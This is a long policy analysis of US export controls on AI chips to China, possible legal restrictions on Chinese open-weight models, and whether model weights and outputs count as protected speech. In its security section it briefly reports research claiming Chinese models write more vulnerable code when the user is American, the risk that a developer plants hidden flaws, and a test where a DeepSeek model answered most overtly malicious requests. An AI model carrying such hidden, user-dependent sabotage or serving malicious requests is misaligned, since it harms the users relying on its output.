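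The researchers found Blackwell patterns in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, although the United States does not allow Blackwell exports to China. Barik reports in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips* that five training runs together needed about 12,000 of these chips, with a plausible range of 7,000 to 22,000. The pattern identifies only the chips that created a model's starting numbers, and other chips may have done the rest of the training. It also does not show where the chips were. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* notes that renting Blackwells abroad did not appear to be illegal at the time.

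Some labs seem to have used chips both inside and outside China. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and of using others in Thailand, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Huang disagreed. In November Bloomberg reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 B300 servers in China, though Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). With the usual eight chips each, those servers would provide 13.8 million TPP, slightly more than the new threshold. The rental trade abroad is much larger. The Wall Street Journal reported on 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and their total TPP would be more than 100 times the threshold.

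Getting chips in these ways is slow and awkward, however. Moonshot had to combine capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers to train Kimi K3 because neither had enough Blackwells, according to a report by The Information summarised in Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. It ran the finished model largely on Nvidia's weaker H20 chips, and stopped accepting new subscribers within 48 hours of the launch because it was short of computing power. Chinese-made chips were not a quick substitute, since customers were waiting up to six months for large servers that use them. The controls may therefore limit how many people a Chinese lab can serve, and how fast it can experiment, more than whether it can train one very good model.

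American policy has also been inconsistent. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China and Macau, and began to judge applications case by case. The conditions in the Federal Register include that shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers, and that buyers must prevent unauthorised remote access. Nvidia can now sell the H200 to China if the shipments are routed so that the United States can collect a 25% tariff. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100. A Shenzhen company can therefore own 758 chips under a licence, while a Malaysian data centre would need a licence to rent the same chips to it.

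Supporters of these sales argue that China will become dependent on American chips, and that stricter controls would only push it to develop its own. Beijing has discouraged companies from buying H20s, which suggests that it takes the danger of dependence seriously.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, a note from Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China, compares the two policies by estimating how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies. If Trump lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, the American advantage peaks at seven times in 2027, then falls by 2030 to five, or to three if China succeeds in expanding its own chip production. If the government enforces the controls strictly and withdraws the H200 licences, the advantage in 2027 is twelve times instead of six. By 2030 it is seventeen times if China's production grows slowly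 and five if it grows quickly.

Strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead for any given level of Chinese production. But by Rhodium's figures, it might achieve nothing if it caused Chinese production to grow quickly, because the lead in 2030 would then be fivefold, the same as under the lenient policy with slow growth. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether China would build its chip industry at the same pace without strict controls. Its government has pursued self-reliance for years, including while Nvidia's sales were legal, so the controls probably account for only part of that effort.

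A lead in compute also does not translate directly into better models. By jhallard's estimate, Chinese labs were only months behind in early 2026 despite having much less compute, and distillation may have helped them. Nearly all this evidence predates the November rule. Fedasiuk expects the rule to significantly affect Chinese labs, but thinks this will depend entirely on enforcement.

### Chips that report their location

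Enforcement is difficult partly because officials often do not know where a chip is after it leaves the exporter. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would bar the export of advanced chips that lack some means of verifying their location.

One proposed method relies on the speed of light:

1. A trusted server in a known place, such as Singapore, sends the chip a random number.
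2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back.
3. The server measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than 300,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away.

Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai could not reply to a signal from Singapore in less than 25 milliseconds. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. The system could still fail if someone extracted the secret key and answered from another machine. A chip that stopped answering might be in China or just switched off.

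Location reports would help most in enforcing licence conditions. The department could license chips for one building in Johor, require regular reports, and learn within days if they had moved. It could also check whether an exporter had obeyed an order to bring chips home. But the reports alone would not let the government move a chip or stop it from working. They also would not reveal rentals, because a chip in Johor may be training a model for a lab in Shenzhen.

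A more powerful version would make the chip stop working unless it regularly received a new authorisation code. The president could then shut down a data centre in another country without seizing anything or getting the host government's consent. This power would go much further than any export rule, and it would apply to allies that bought American chips as well as to smugglers. Nvidia has publicly opposed built-in kill switches, arguing that hackers could exploit them. Foreign buyers might also turn to Chinese chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that the H20 could be tracked or disabled remotely.

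These objections are strong against remote shutdown but weaker against location checks, which reveal little beyond what customers already tell the exporter. Nvidia itself announced optional location software in December 2025. But an optional check would do little against smugglers, who would leave it off.

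## Restricting models that were developed abroad

Chip controls affect a foreign developer before it finishes a model. Once the developer publishes the weights, an American company can download them without permission, and the US government has power mainly over that company and its cloud providers. The Trump administration considered several restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in 2026, but its strongest action against one was to bar DeepSeek from government systems.

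### What makes a model foreign

American law has no general definition of a foreign AI model. Officials could look at where the developer is based, who owns it, where the model was trained or where the model runs. The most workable definition treats a model as foreign-developed if an organisation based abroad, or controlled by a foreign parent, trained its weights. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) similarly treats models as Chinese because companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot developed them.

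Where a model was trained is a poor test of whether it is foreign, because developers can rent chips almost anywhere. Under that test, a model that a Beijing lab trained in Virginia would count as American. Where a model is hosted matters for privacy, since it determines which government can demand the users' data, but it does not change who developed the model.

| Case | What points abroad | What points home | Result under the developer test |
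|---|---|---|---|
| An American cloud company runs Kimi K3 in Virginia | Developer, owner | Hosting | Foreign-developed, though prompts need not leave the country |
| A Texas hospital downloaded Qwen in 2025 and runs it offline | Developer, owner | Hosting, physical control | Foreign-developed, though Alibaba has no further contact with the copy |
| A Singapore company trains a model for its Shenzhen parent | Developer, owner | Nothing | Chinese, because of the parent |
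| An American lab trains a model in Abu Dhabi | Place of training | Developer, owner | American |
| An American company fine-tunes a Chinese model and sells the result | Developer of the base model | Developer and owner of the product | Disputed |

The last case is common. Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX bought in August 2026, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 100,000 derivatives on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to longform.social's account of the paper *Two Loops*.

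A company could evade a rule that covered only the original models by slightly fine-tuning one and renaming it. But a rule that covered everything made using a Chinese model would be almost impossible to obey. The Department of Homeland Security's order against DeepSeek covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". That wording plainly includes fine-tuned DeepSeek models, but it might also include ordinary accounting software that a programmer wrote with DeepSeek's help, even though the finished program contains no part of the model. A better rule would cover any model built from the foreign weights, since fine-tuning leaves much of the original training in place, and exclude software that the model only helped to write.

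### The emergency powers in IEEPA

The broadest existing power over foreign models is IEEPA, the statute that Trump used for his tariffs. Under the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, the president has to meet these conditions:

1. There is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, and it comes wholly or substantially from abroad.
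2. The president declares a national emergency over that threat. The powers serve no other purpose, so a new threat needs a new declaration.
3. The order concerns a listed kind of financial transaction, or property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest".
4. The president reports to Congress immediately, explaining why the action is necessary, and again at least every six months.

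Anyone who breaks an order faces a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations can bring a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison.

Judges seldom question a president's view that something is an emergency, so a challenger would do better to dispute that a foreign interest exists. That interest is obvious when an American company pays Alibaba for access to a closed model, but much less so for the Texas hospital. The government would argue that "any" interest includes a remote one, and the Treasury's sanctions rules typically define "interest" as one "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". Alibaba wrote the licence and may own a copyright in the weights. The hospital would reply that Alibaba earns nothing from its copy and cannot recall it, and that it is unclear whether copyright protects weights.

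The licence terms could therefore matter a great deal. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer that can demand such an agreement has a continuing claim on the user, which makes a foreign interest easier to prove.

If the interest exists, IEEPA covers "holding" and "use" as well as imports, so the president could order the hospital to stop using a copy it already has. But the act protects trade in informational materials, which may include model weights, as the next section discusses.

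### Freezing a model and taking it

IEEPA normally lets a president freeze property but not take ownership of it. If Alibaba stored the weights of a closed model on rented servers in Virginia, a freeze would leave Alibaba as their owner, but the hosting company could not run them for customers or send them back to China without a licence. Officials might also demand records about the model, because the act lets the president require "complete information" about the property.

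The president can confiscate property only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or when a foreign country or foreign nationals have attacked it. The owner must also be a foreign person, organisation or country that the president determines planned, authorised, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. Ownership then passes to whichever agency or person the president chooses. To give Alibaba's weights to a national laboratory, the president would therefore have to connect Alibaba to hostilities or an attack. The government might argue that a large state-backed hacking campaign was an attack, since the act does not define the term.

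The confiscation clause covers only foreigners' property, so it is of little use against an American lab. Owning shares in the lab does not make a foreign investor an owner of its weights. The clause is also of little use against open-weight models, since the government can download those like anyone else.

### What the tariff ruling changes

In *Learning Resources*, the Supreme Court read the nine verbs in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), such as "regulate", "nullify" and "prohibit", as separate kinds of presidential action, none of which covers raising revenue. An order forbidding American companies to import or use Kimi K3 is much less likely to be struck down than a tariff, because the act expressly allows the president to prohibit imports and use.

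The ruling is a bigger threat to orders that go beyond a ban. For example, a president might let companies keep using Kimi if they paid the Treasury 10% of what they spent running it. The payment looks like a tax, and the Court would probably reject it even if the government called it a licence fee.

Another example is an order that the White House considered and then dropped. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), it would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. The guarantee could count as a licence condition, since IEEPA lets the president act through licences. The liability is harder to justify. If it meant that victims of a breach could sue the host, the president would be creating a new legal claim, which none of IEEPA's nine verbs describes.

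Opponents of a complete ban could also invoke the major questions doctrine, since many American businesses depend on these models. Three of the justices took the fact that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century as a sign that the law did not authorize them. That argument would be weaker against a ban on software, because the Commerce Department has already imposed one.

### The ICTS rules and the Kaspersky ban

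In May 2019 Trump signed Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency under IEEPA over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit information and communications technology and services (ICTS). According to the Harvard Law Review, the order was a poor basis for restricting Fable because it was about imports. That focus on imports makes it a much better basis for restricting Kimi.

Under the rules that implement the order, the Commerce Department can prohibit a transaction if it poses an undue or unacceptable risk and involves technology designed, developed, manufactured or supplied by a company that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. Before deciding, the department gives the parties its initial findings and a chance to respond or propose safeguards. China is a listed adversary, so Moonshot and Alibaba meet the condition about the developer. A French lab with no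 ties to a foreign adversary would not meet it, even if its model posed an unacceptable risk.

Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, was the first company to lose its American business this way. In June 2024 the department banned new sales of its software in the United States and, from the end of September, updates to copies that Americans already had. Customers could legally keep the program, but antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so the department did not need to make anyone delete it.

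The same ban would work poorly on an open-weight model. It could stop Moonshot from selling Americans access to Kimi over the internet, but downloaded copies would keep working just as well without updates. The department would have to ban using the model, which its rules appear to allow, and then find the users. The security argument is also weaker for a model on an isolated server than for antivirus software, which can read every file on a computer and regularly contacts its maker.

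Restrictions on Chinese models may follow the same path as those on Kaspersky. Mondaq's *DNI issues first FASCSA exclusion and removal order against Acronis AG* traces the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act to a 2017 directive that removed Kaspersky from federal agencies. The government extended that ban to the public seven years later.

Commerce has also used the ICTS rules to restrict a whole category of products. In January 2025 it restricted Chinese and Russian software in internet-connected cars, but it exempted open-source software unless a company had modified it for its own product without sharing the result. If Commerce applied the same exemption to AI, it might exempt Kimi's published weights but restrict Composer 2.

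### The grid order as a template

Trump used a similar approach for the electricity grid on 26 August 2026. According to National Law Review (2026), Executive Order 14421 declares an emergency over foreign-produced grid equipment and lets the Energy Department review transactions one by one. The department can prohibit a purchase, allow it with safeguards or set conditions for equipment that is already running. It must find both a link to a "Covered Foreign Entity" and one of the security risks named in the order.

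An order on AI models could follow the same pattern. A bank might be allowed to keep a Chinese model on an isolated server, while a water company would have to remove the same model from its control systems. This seems much more sensible than a single rule for every user, though officials would have to review a very large number of uses.

The order's definition of "foreign-produced" would not transfer well to AI models. It covers equipment not manufactured, produced or assembled in the United States, so a model's status would depend on where it was trained. The department has asked the public how to treat refurbished products and foreign components, and fine-tuned models raise much the same problem.

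The order also covers associated software and remote access. A Chinese model built into the control software of a foreign-made battery could already fall under it if the Energy Department made the necessary findings.

### What the government has done about Chinese models

The earliest restrictions applied to officials' devices. The Commerce Department and the Navy banned DeepSeek from their devices, and New York, Tennessee and Virginia restricted its use by government personnel, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026).

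On 24 July 2026 Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. The public notice followed on 20 October. Mullin's reasons included DeepSeek's servers in China, Chinese laws that give the state access to company data, and possible malware. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* reports that agencies can ask for exceptions, for instance if they could not otherwise carry out a critical function.

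The Department of War and the director of national intelligence issued their own orders, which cover a narrower range of products than the civilian order, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) reports that contractors with the relevant clause in a civilian contract must look for DeepSeek in what they supply and in how they do the work, and report anything they find within three business days. The civilian order does not stop private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek in other work. The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry still called it discriminatory and asked the United States to revoke it.

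No comparable order names Qwen or Kimi. However, a September advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA linked the developers of both models, along with DeepSeek and three other companies, to large-scale distillation of American models. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) lists all six companies.

The administration has hesitated to go further. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List in June, but officials held off to avoid friction with Beijing. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers. They retreated after executives at Nvidia,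 Microsoft, Google and Meta defended open models, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which cites New York Times reporting. The Commerce Department's November rule on remote access restricted chips but left Americans free to use Chinese models.

Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List would probably not have stopped Americans from downloading its models, although one of Axios' sources said a listing would "effectively" cut off American access. The list restricts what Americans send to a company, and someone who downloads published weights sends the company nothing of value. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, is already on the list, and Americans can still download its models.

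On 20 November two House chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation. Airbnb told them it used Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash had authorised several Chinese model families. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, said it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the chairmen recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and barring the use of federal cybersecurity grants to pay for them. They did not propose banning ordinary private use.

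Some lawmakers have gone further. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 that would ban imports of Chinese AI technology. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill from June 2025, would have the government keep a list of models from adversary countries and exclude them from federal agencies.

### What the TikTok law adds

Congress can restrict a foreign product in ways that a president cannot under IEEPA. In 2020 Trump ordered a ban on dealings with ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, but federal judges blocked its main parts because IEEPA protects information and personal communication. In April 2024 Congress passed a law on TikTok that had no such exceptions and did not require an emergency. The Supreme Court upheld it against a free speech challenge in January 2025 (see the next section).

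The law made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to distribute or maintain TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. Stores and hosts that violate the law face penalties of up to $5,000 for each American user. The president can also designate other apps under a foreign adversary's control, after public notice and a report to Congress. A company counts as controlled if it has its headquarters in an adversary country, if people or companies from there own at least 20% of it, or if it is subject to their direction.

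DeepSeek's chatbot app probably falls outside this law, which covers services where users can see content that others post. Published weights are even less likely to be covered, because a model on an American server is not an app that DeepSeek operates. Congress would need a new statute for models. That statute could use the same 20% test and place the duty on cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face, which are few enough to supervise.

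Forcing a sale would not be a useful way to restrict an open-weight model. An American buyer of Moonshot's American business could take over its customers, but the weights of Moonshot's Kimi models would still carry the effects of their Chinese training. A sale would make more sense for a closed model that a foreign company served to Americans.

A statute's effect also depends on the president's willingness to enforce it. Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement against TikTok during 2025, and the company restructured its American business only in January 2026.

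### The security case and its cost

The strongest evidence against DeepSeek concerns its app, which sends what users type to servers in China. Companies that run the weights themselves avoid this problem, which is one reason open-weight models are popular. Mullin's order still bans both the app and self-hosted weights. This caution is reasonable for agencies, since they can choose other suppliers and a leak may do serious harm.

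Hidden behaviour is harder to assess. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Senator Tom Cotton (2026) cites research finding that Chinese models write more vulnerable code when the user is American, and adds that military contractors use Cursor's tools. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls the House report "handwavy" on this point, because any AI system may have risks that testing misses. He notes that DoorDash already treats these models' output as untrusted. Uren is right that careful users can reduce the danger, but the risk still differs between suppliers because a Chinese developer may face pressure from its government to plant a flaw.

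Criminal misuse of foreign models is a serious risk, but barring Americans from using them would hardly reduce it, because someone willing to break into a bank would also ignore an American import rule. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reports a test in which a DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Garbarino and Moolenaar describe attacks on South Korean banks in which the hacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model.

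The chairmen mainly compare Chinese models to Huawei's equipment, which was cheap and spread through rural phone networks until Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. Chinese models are also spreading because they are cheap, but the comparison is weaker on control, because Moonshot cannot withdraw weights that people have downloaded in the way that Huawei could stop supporting its equipment. If Beijing restricted overseas access to new models, which it has reportedly considered, American companies would keep their old ones and gradually fall behind. The chairmen estimate that replacing a model can take months of work, whereas the Huawei replacement has taken years.

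A ban would be expensive for users. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, the unit of text by which providers charge. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens in American requests through the routing service OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Restrictions on American models can add to this demand. In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter about access to AI models, senators argued that the administration's unpredictable approach was giving companies more reason to adopt Chinese ones.

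This evidence gives good reason to keep Chinese models out of government, military contracts and the control systems of power and water companies, but little reason to stop an online shop from using Qwen to sort its emails.

### Measures that still work on published weights

Contract rules are the easiest to enforce. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FASCSA orders* (2026) bars agencies from obtaining covered products, "including contractor use". A defence supplier that must certify what it uses risks losing its contracts if it lies, regardless of when it downloaded the model.

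A ban on hosting would affect many more people. Most companies lack the hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3, so they depend on cloud providers, which officials can inspect. IEEPA or the ICTS rules might support such a ban if the government could show a foreign interest in weights that an American company runs for American customers. The cloud ban that officials discussed in July, as The Decoder describes it, would instead have stopped cloud companies from dealing with the Chinese developers. An American provider could still have hosted weights it had already downloaded.

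Requiring disclosure would burden users less than restricting the models. A company that fine-tunes a model knows which model it started from, so Congress could require it to tell its customers. A power company, for example, could then refuse products built on Chinese models. The requirement would work even for renamed derivatives, provided each developer in the chain was honest.

An order for everyone to delete their copies of a foreign model would be nearly useless, because officials have no way to find a file on a private computer. Large companies would probably obey, but hobbyists and criminals could ignore it.

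The chairmen also want the government to pay for an American alternative, with public computing power and lawful access to frontier models for training. Uren considers this their best idea. It needs money from Congress but no new coercive power. Airbnb and DoorDash said they chose Chinese models because the models were cheap, flexible and good enough, and an American alternative would address those reasons.

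## When a model counts as protected speech or information

Congress could remove most of the legal limits on executive power over AI by passing a clearer statute, but not the First Amendment, which forbids abridging "the freedom of speech" and binds Congress as well as the president. Someone challenging a ban on Kimi K3, or an order like the one against Fable, might therefore argue that no statute could authorise it.

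The claim that AI is speech can refer to source code, published weights, model outputs, or users' interest in receiving those outputs. Courts have protected source code and the right to receive information, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the First Amendment protects weights or a chatbot's answers.

### Source code

In the 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department refused him permission to publish either the code or his paper about it. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and write it for people as well as machines to read. The majority expressly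 did not decide whether the same was true of object code.

The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government let Bernstein post his code before they ruled (Rozenshtein 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). *Bernstein* is therefore not binding precedent, though judges still cite it.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) binds federal courts in four states. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in restricting it. A year later the Second Circuit also treated a program for unlocking DVDs as partly speech, but upheld an order against distributing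 it.

### Weights

Nobody writes model weights by hand. Rozenshtein contrasts a short program that anyone with basic Python can follow with a model's weights, a list of numbers that would mean nothing even to a skilled engineer. On this view, weights are mainly instructions to a machine, like object code. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training a model, which engineers discuss and teach, but not the weights.

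A developer could answer that researchers learn a great deal by studying published weights. Rozenshtein borrows a reply from the law professor Orin Kerr, who pointed out that a padlock isn't speech even though handing it to someone is the best way to explain how it works. Otherwise, the First Amendment would cover every object that people can learn about by studying it.

The argument for protecting weights is stronger if it treats them as a tool for speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used, although ink expresses nothing. Rozenshtein similarly concedes that the government could not ban video games just because their object code is not speech. But most people use AI models through the cloud, so he thinks they don't need the weights. That is true of someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe, but it is less convincing for a hospital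 that keeps patient records offline or a company that wants to change how a model behaves.

Another essay on the legal site Lawfare goes further and calls language models "pure speech", because of how developers make them and the material they use. Training on text isn't enough to show that a model is speech, since spam filters also learn from text.

### Outputs

A model's answers look much more like speech, but it is unclear whose speech they are. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out that ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of a beetle that OpenAI's engineers know nothing about, or pick a favourite Beatle whom everyone at the company would reject. Such answers seem to express nobody's ideas. The free speech group FIRE disagrees, arguing in *California’s new chatbot law has a free speech problem* that developers express themselves through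 their choices of training data, fine-tuning, standing instructions and filters.

The closest Supreme Court decision is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how social media companies remove and rank posts. The Court sent the cases back for more analysis, but explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects other people's posts according to its own standards. It did not decide whether this also applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company that let an AI tool make those decisions would still be making an expressive choice.

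In August 2026, in *Meta v. Bonta*, Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law on addictive feeds for children, comparing the feeds to "a mirror" of users' own interests, according to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*.

Chatbots share features with both kinds of feed. They respond to what a user asks, but the written values Anthropic trains into Claude resemble the content standards in *Moody*. The D.C. Circuit has treated this training as control over Claude's design, so the government would find it awkward to argue that Claude's answers do not reflect Anthropic's choices.

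In 2023 the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create sites with messages she rejected. If training a model is an editorial choice, a similar argument would help Anthropic resist an order to retrain Claude with different values. The analogy fits a model that writes political essays much better than one that steers a drone, because the drone model's outputs are actions, not messages.

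Trial courts have not agreed on whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 the judge was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech (quoted in FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*). She did allow the company to rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words (Akin, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*). The ruling came early and left the question open for later in the case. The law firm Davis+Gilbert contrasts it with a Georgia state court's suggestion that outputs could be expressive speech.

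### The right to receive

Users may have a better First Amendment claim than developers, because theirs does not depend on finding a human author. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold foreign mail that officials judged to be communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card requesting it. Corliss Lamont had sued over a copy of the *Peking Review*. The Court ruled that the law burdened the addressee's rights, whatever rights the publisher in Beijing had.

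The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A Chinese developer such as Moonshot therefore could not bring a speech claim against a ban on its Kimi models, but their American users could.

EFF (2025), the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, warns that without protection for outputs, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. Even the Lawfare essay arguing that outputs are not human expression accepts that courts would rightly strike down such a ban, so the main disagreement is over safety rules.

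*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) shows how far the government can restrict the right to receive information. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the 2024 sale-or-ban law raised a First Amendment question, then upheld it as a content-neutral measure to stop China from collecting data from TikTok's roughly 170 million American users. The government had also argued that Beijing might manipulate what Americans saw, but the Court did not rely on this argument. Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that the law was content-neutral but agreed that it should be upheld.

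That reasoning could support a ban on DeepSeek's app, which sends what users type to China, but not a ban on running DeepSeek's weights, because a model on an American server need not send anything to its developer. To ban the weights, officials would have to cite another danger, such as hidden flaws in the code the model writes. If they instead objected that the model refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, they would be restricting it for its content, much as the Post Office did with Lamont's magazine.

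### The Berman Amendment

In 1988, after customs officers had seized books and magazines from embargoed countries, Congress passed an amendment to IEEPA by Representative Howard Berman. Under the amendment, IEEPA gives the president no authority to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress widened the clause in 1994 because the Treasury had read it narrowly. It now applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission" and lists examples including publications, films, CD-ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds.

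The Berman Amendment stopped most of Trump's 2020 order against TikTok. The government argued that it was restricting business services, such as app stores and hosting, not the videos. Judges in Washington and Philadelphia answered that cutting off the services would indirectly block the videos, which were informational materials. A judge in San Francisco blocked the order against WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, because it raised serious First Amendment questions. Many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app. President Biden revoked both orders in 2021, before any appeals court had decided what the amendment covers.

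Published weights have a reasonable claim to be informational materials under the Berman Amendment. The amendment applies regardless of format, and its non-exhaustive list of examples includes CD-ROMs, which often carried software. The Treasury applies the amendment only to material that is complete when the transaction takes place, which includes Kimi K3's weights but not outputs the model has yet to generate.

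The government would reply that everything on the list is something people read, watch or listen to. The Justice Department's 2025 rules on selling Americans' data abroad keep the exemption but limit it to expressive material and exclude technical or functional data (eCFR, *Information or informational materials*). The Commerce Department's Kaspersky ban, which also rests on IEEPA, similarly exempted purely informational training and advice.

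The government's reading seems better for weights alone. The TikTok rulings are still a problem for that reading, because judges protected TikTok's app, which is also software, for the sake of the videos it carried. Users could argue that Kimi's weights likewise carry information. But people had already made TikTok's videos, whereas a model composes its answers on request.

Even a favourable ruling on weights would not help everyone. The amendment excludes many exports that other laws control, so it protects someone importing Kimi better than someone exporting an American model. It also limits only IEEPA and the orders that rest on it, including the ICTS rules. ECRA, the statute behind the Fable order, has no such exception, as Harvard Law Review notes. The Commerce Department's regulations under ECRA exempt published software, but the department can amend them. Congress can also pass a ban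 without the exception, as it did with TikTok in 2024.

### The constitutional argument against banning weights

A developer that wanted to publish its weights, or a user who wanted to download foreign ones, might argue as follows:

1. Publishing information is speech, and computer code can be information, as *Junger* held.
2. Weights deserve the same protection, either because they contain information or because people need them to express and receive it.
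3. A ban on publishing weights is a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. A ban on importing them violates the user's right to receive, as in *Lamont*.
4. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, and the government cannot justify one merely by citing national security.
5. The government cannot prove that publishing a particular model would cause certain and immediate disaster.

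Most of the dispute concerns the second step. If a court rejects it, developers lose their own claim, and only users' interest in running the model remains. A court that accepted the second step might still reject the fourth, because the government can restrict code for what it does. The Second Circuit allowed this for the DVD program. In 2000 it also declined to protect software that generated instructions for trading currency futures, because customers were supposed to follow them mechanically. Mark and Scher cite a 2008 case in which a judge upheld an indictment for exporting nuclear simulation software, despite the defendant's argument that code is speech.

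The legal test for restrictions like these comes from David O'Brien, who burned his draft card in 1966 to protest against the Vietnam War. He lost because, as FIRE's *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?* explains, the law punished him for destroying the card and not for his message. How much the government has to prove depends on which kind of restriction it imposes:

| Kind of restriction | What the government must show | Possible AI case |
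|---|---|---|
| Order against publishing particular information | Harm that is nearly certain, immediate and irreparable | An injunction against a paper on training methods |
| Rule aimed at a topic or viewpoint (strict scrutiny) | A compelling interest, and a rule that restricts no more speech than necessary | A ban on models that repeat Chinese propaganda |
| Rule aimed at function, with a side effect on speech (intermediate scrutiny) | An important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and a burden not much greater than necessary | A ban on releasing weights that can break into corporate networks |
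| Rule on conduct with no speech in it | A rational purpose | A spending limit on an AI agent that buys shares |

A ban on publishing the weights of one model with proven hacking capabilities would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. Lawfare compares safety rules to a ban on fires in a dry summer, which is lawful even if it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. The government's case would weaken if other published models had the same capabilities, because the ban would then prevent little harm. A ban on all Chinese weights would be harder to defend, since it would treat a hospital's offline model like one that controls a power station.

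Some safety rules do target content, such as a requirement that models refuse to explain how to make a bioweapon, so Mark and Scher think a court might apply strict scrutiny to them. They think the bioweapon rule could pass, because in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Supreme Court let the government forbid people to teach even peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

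### Licensing models

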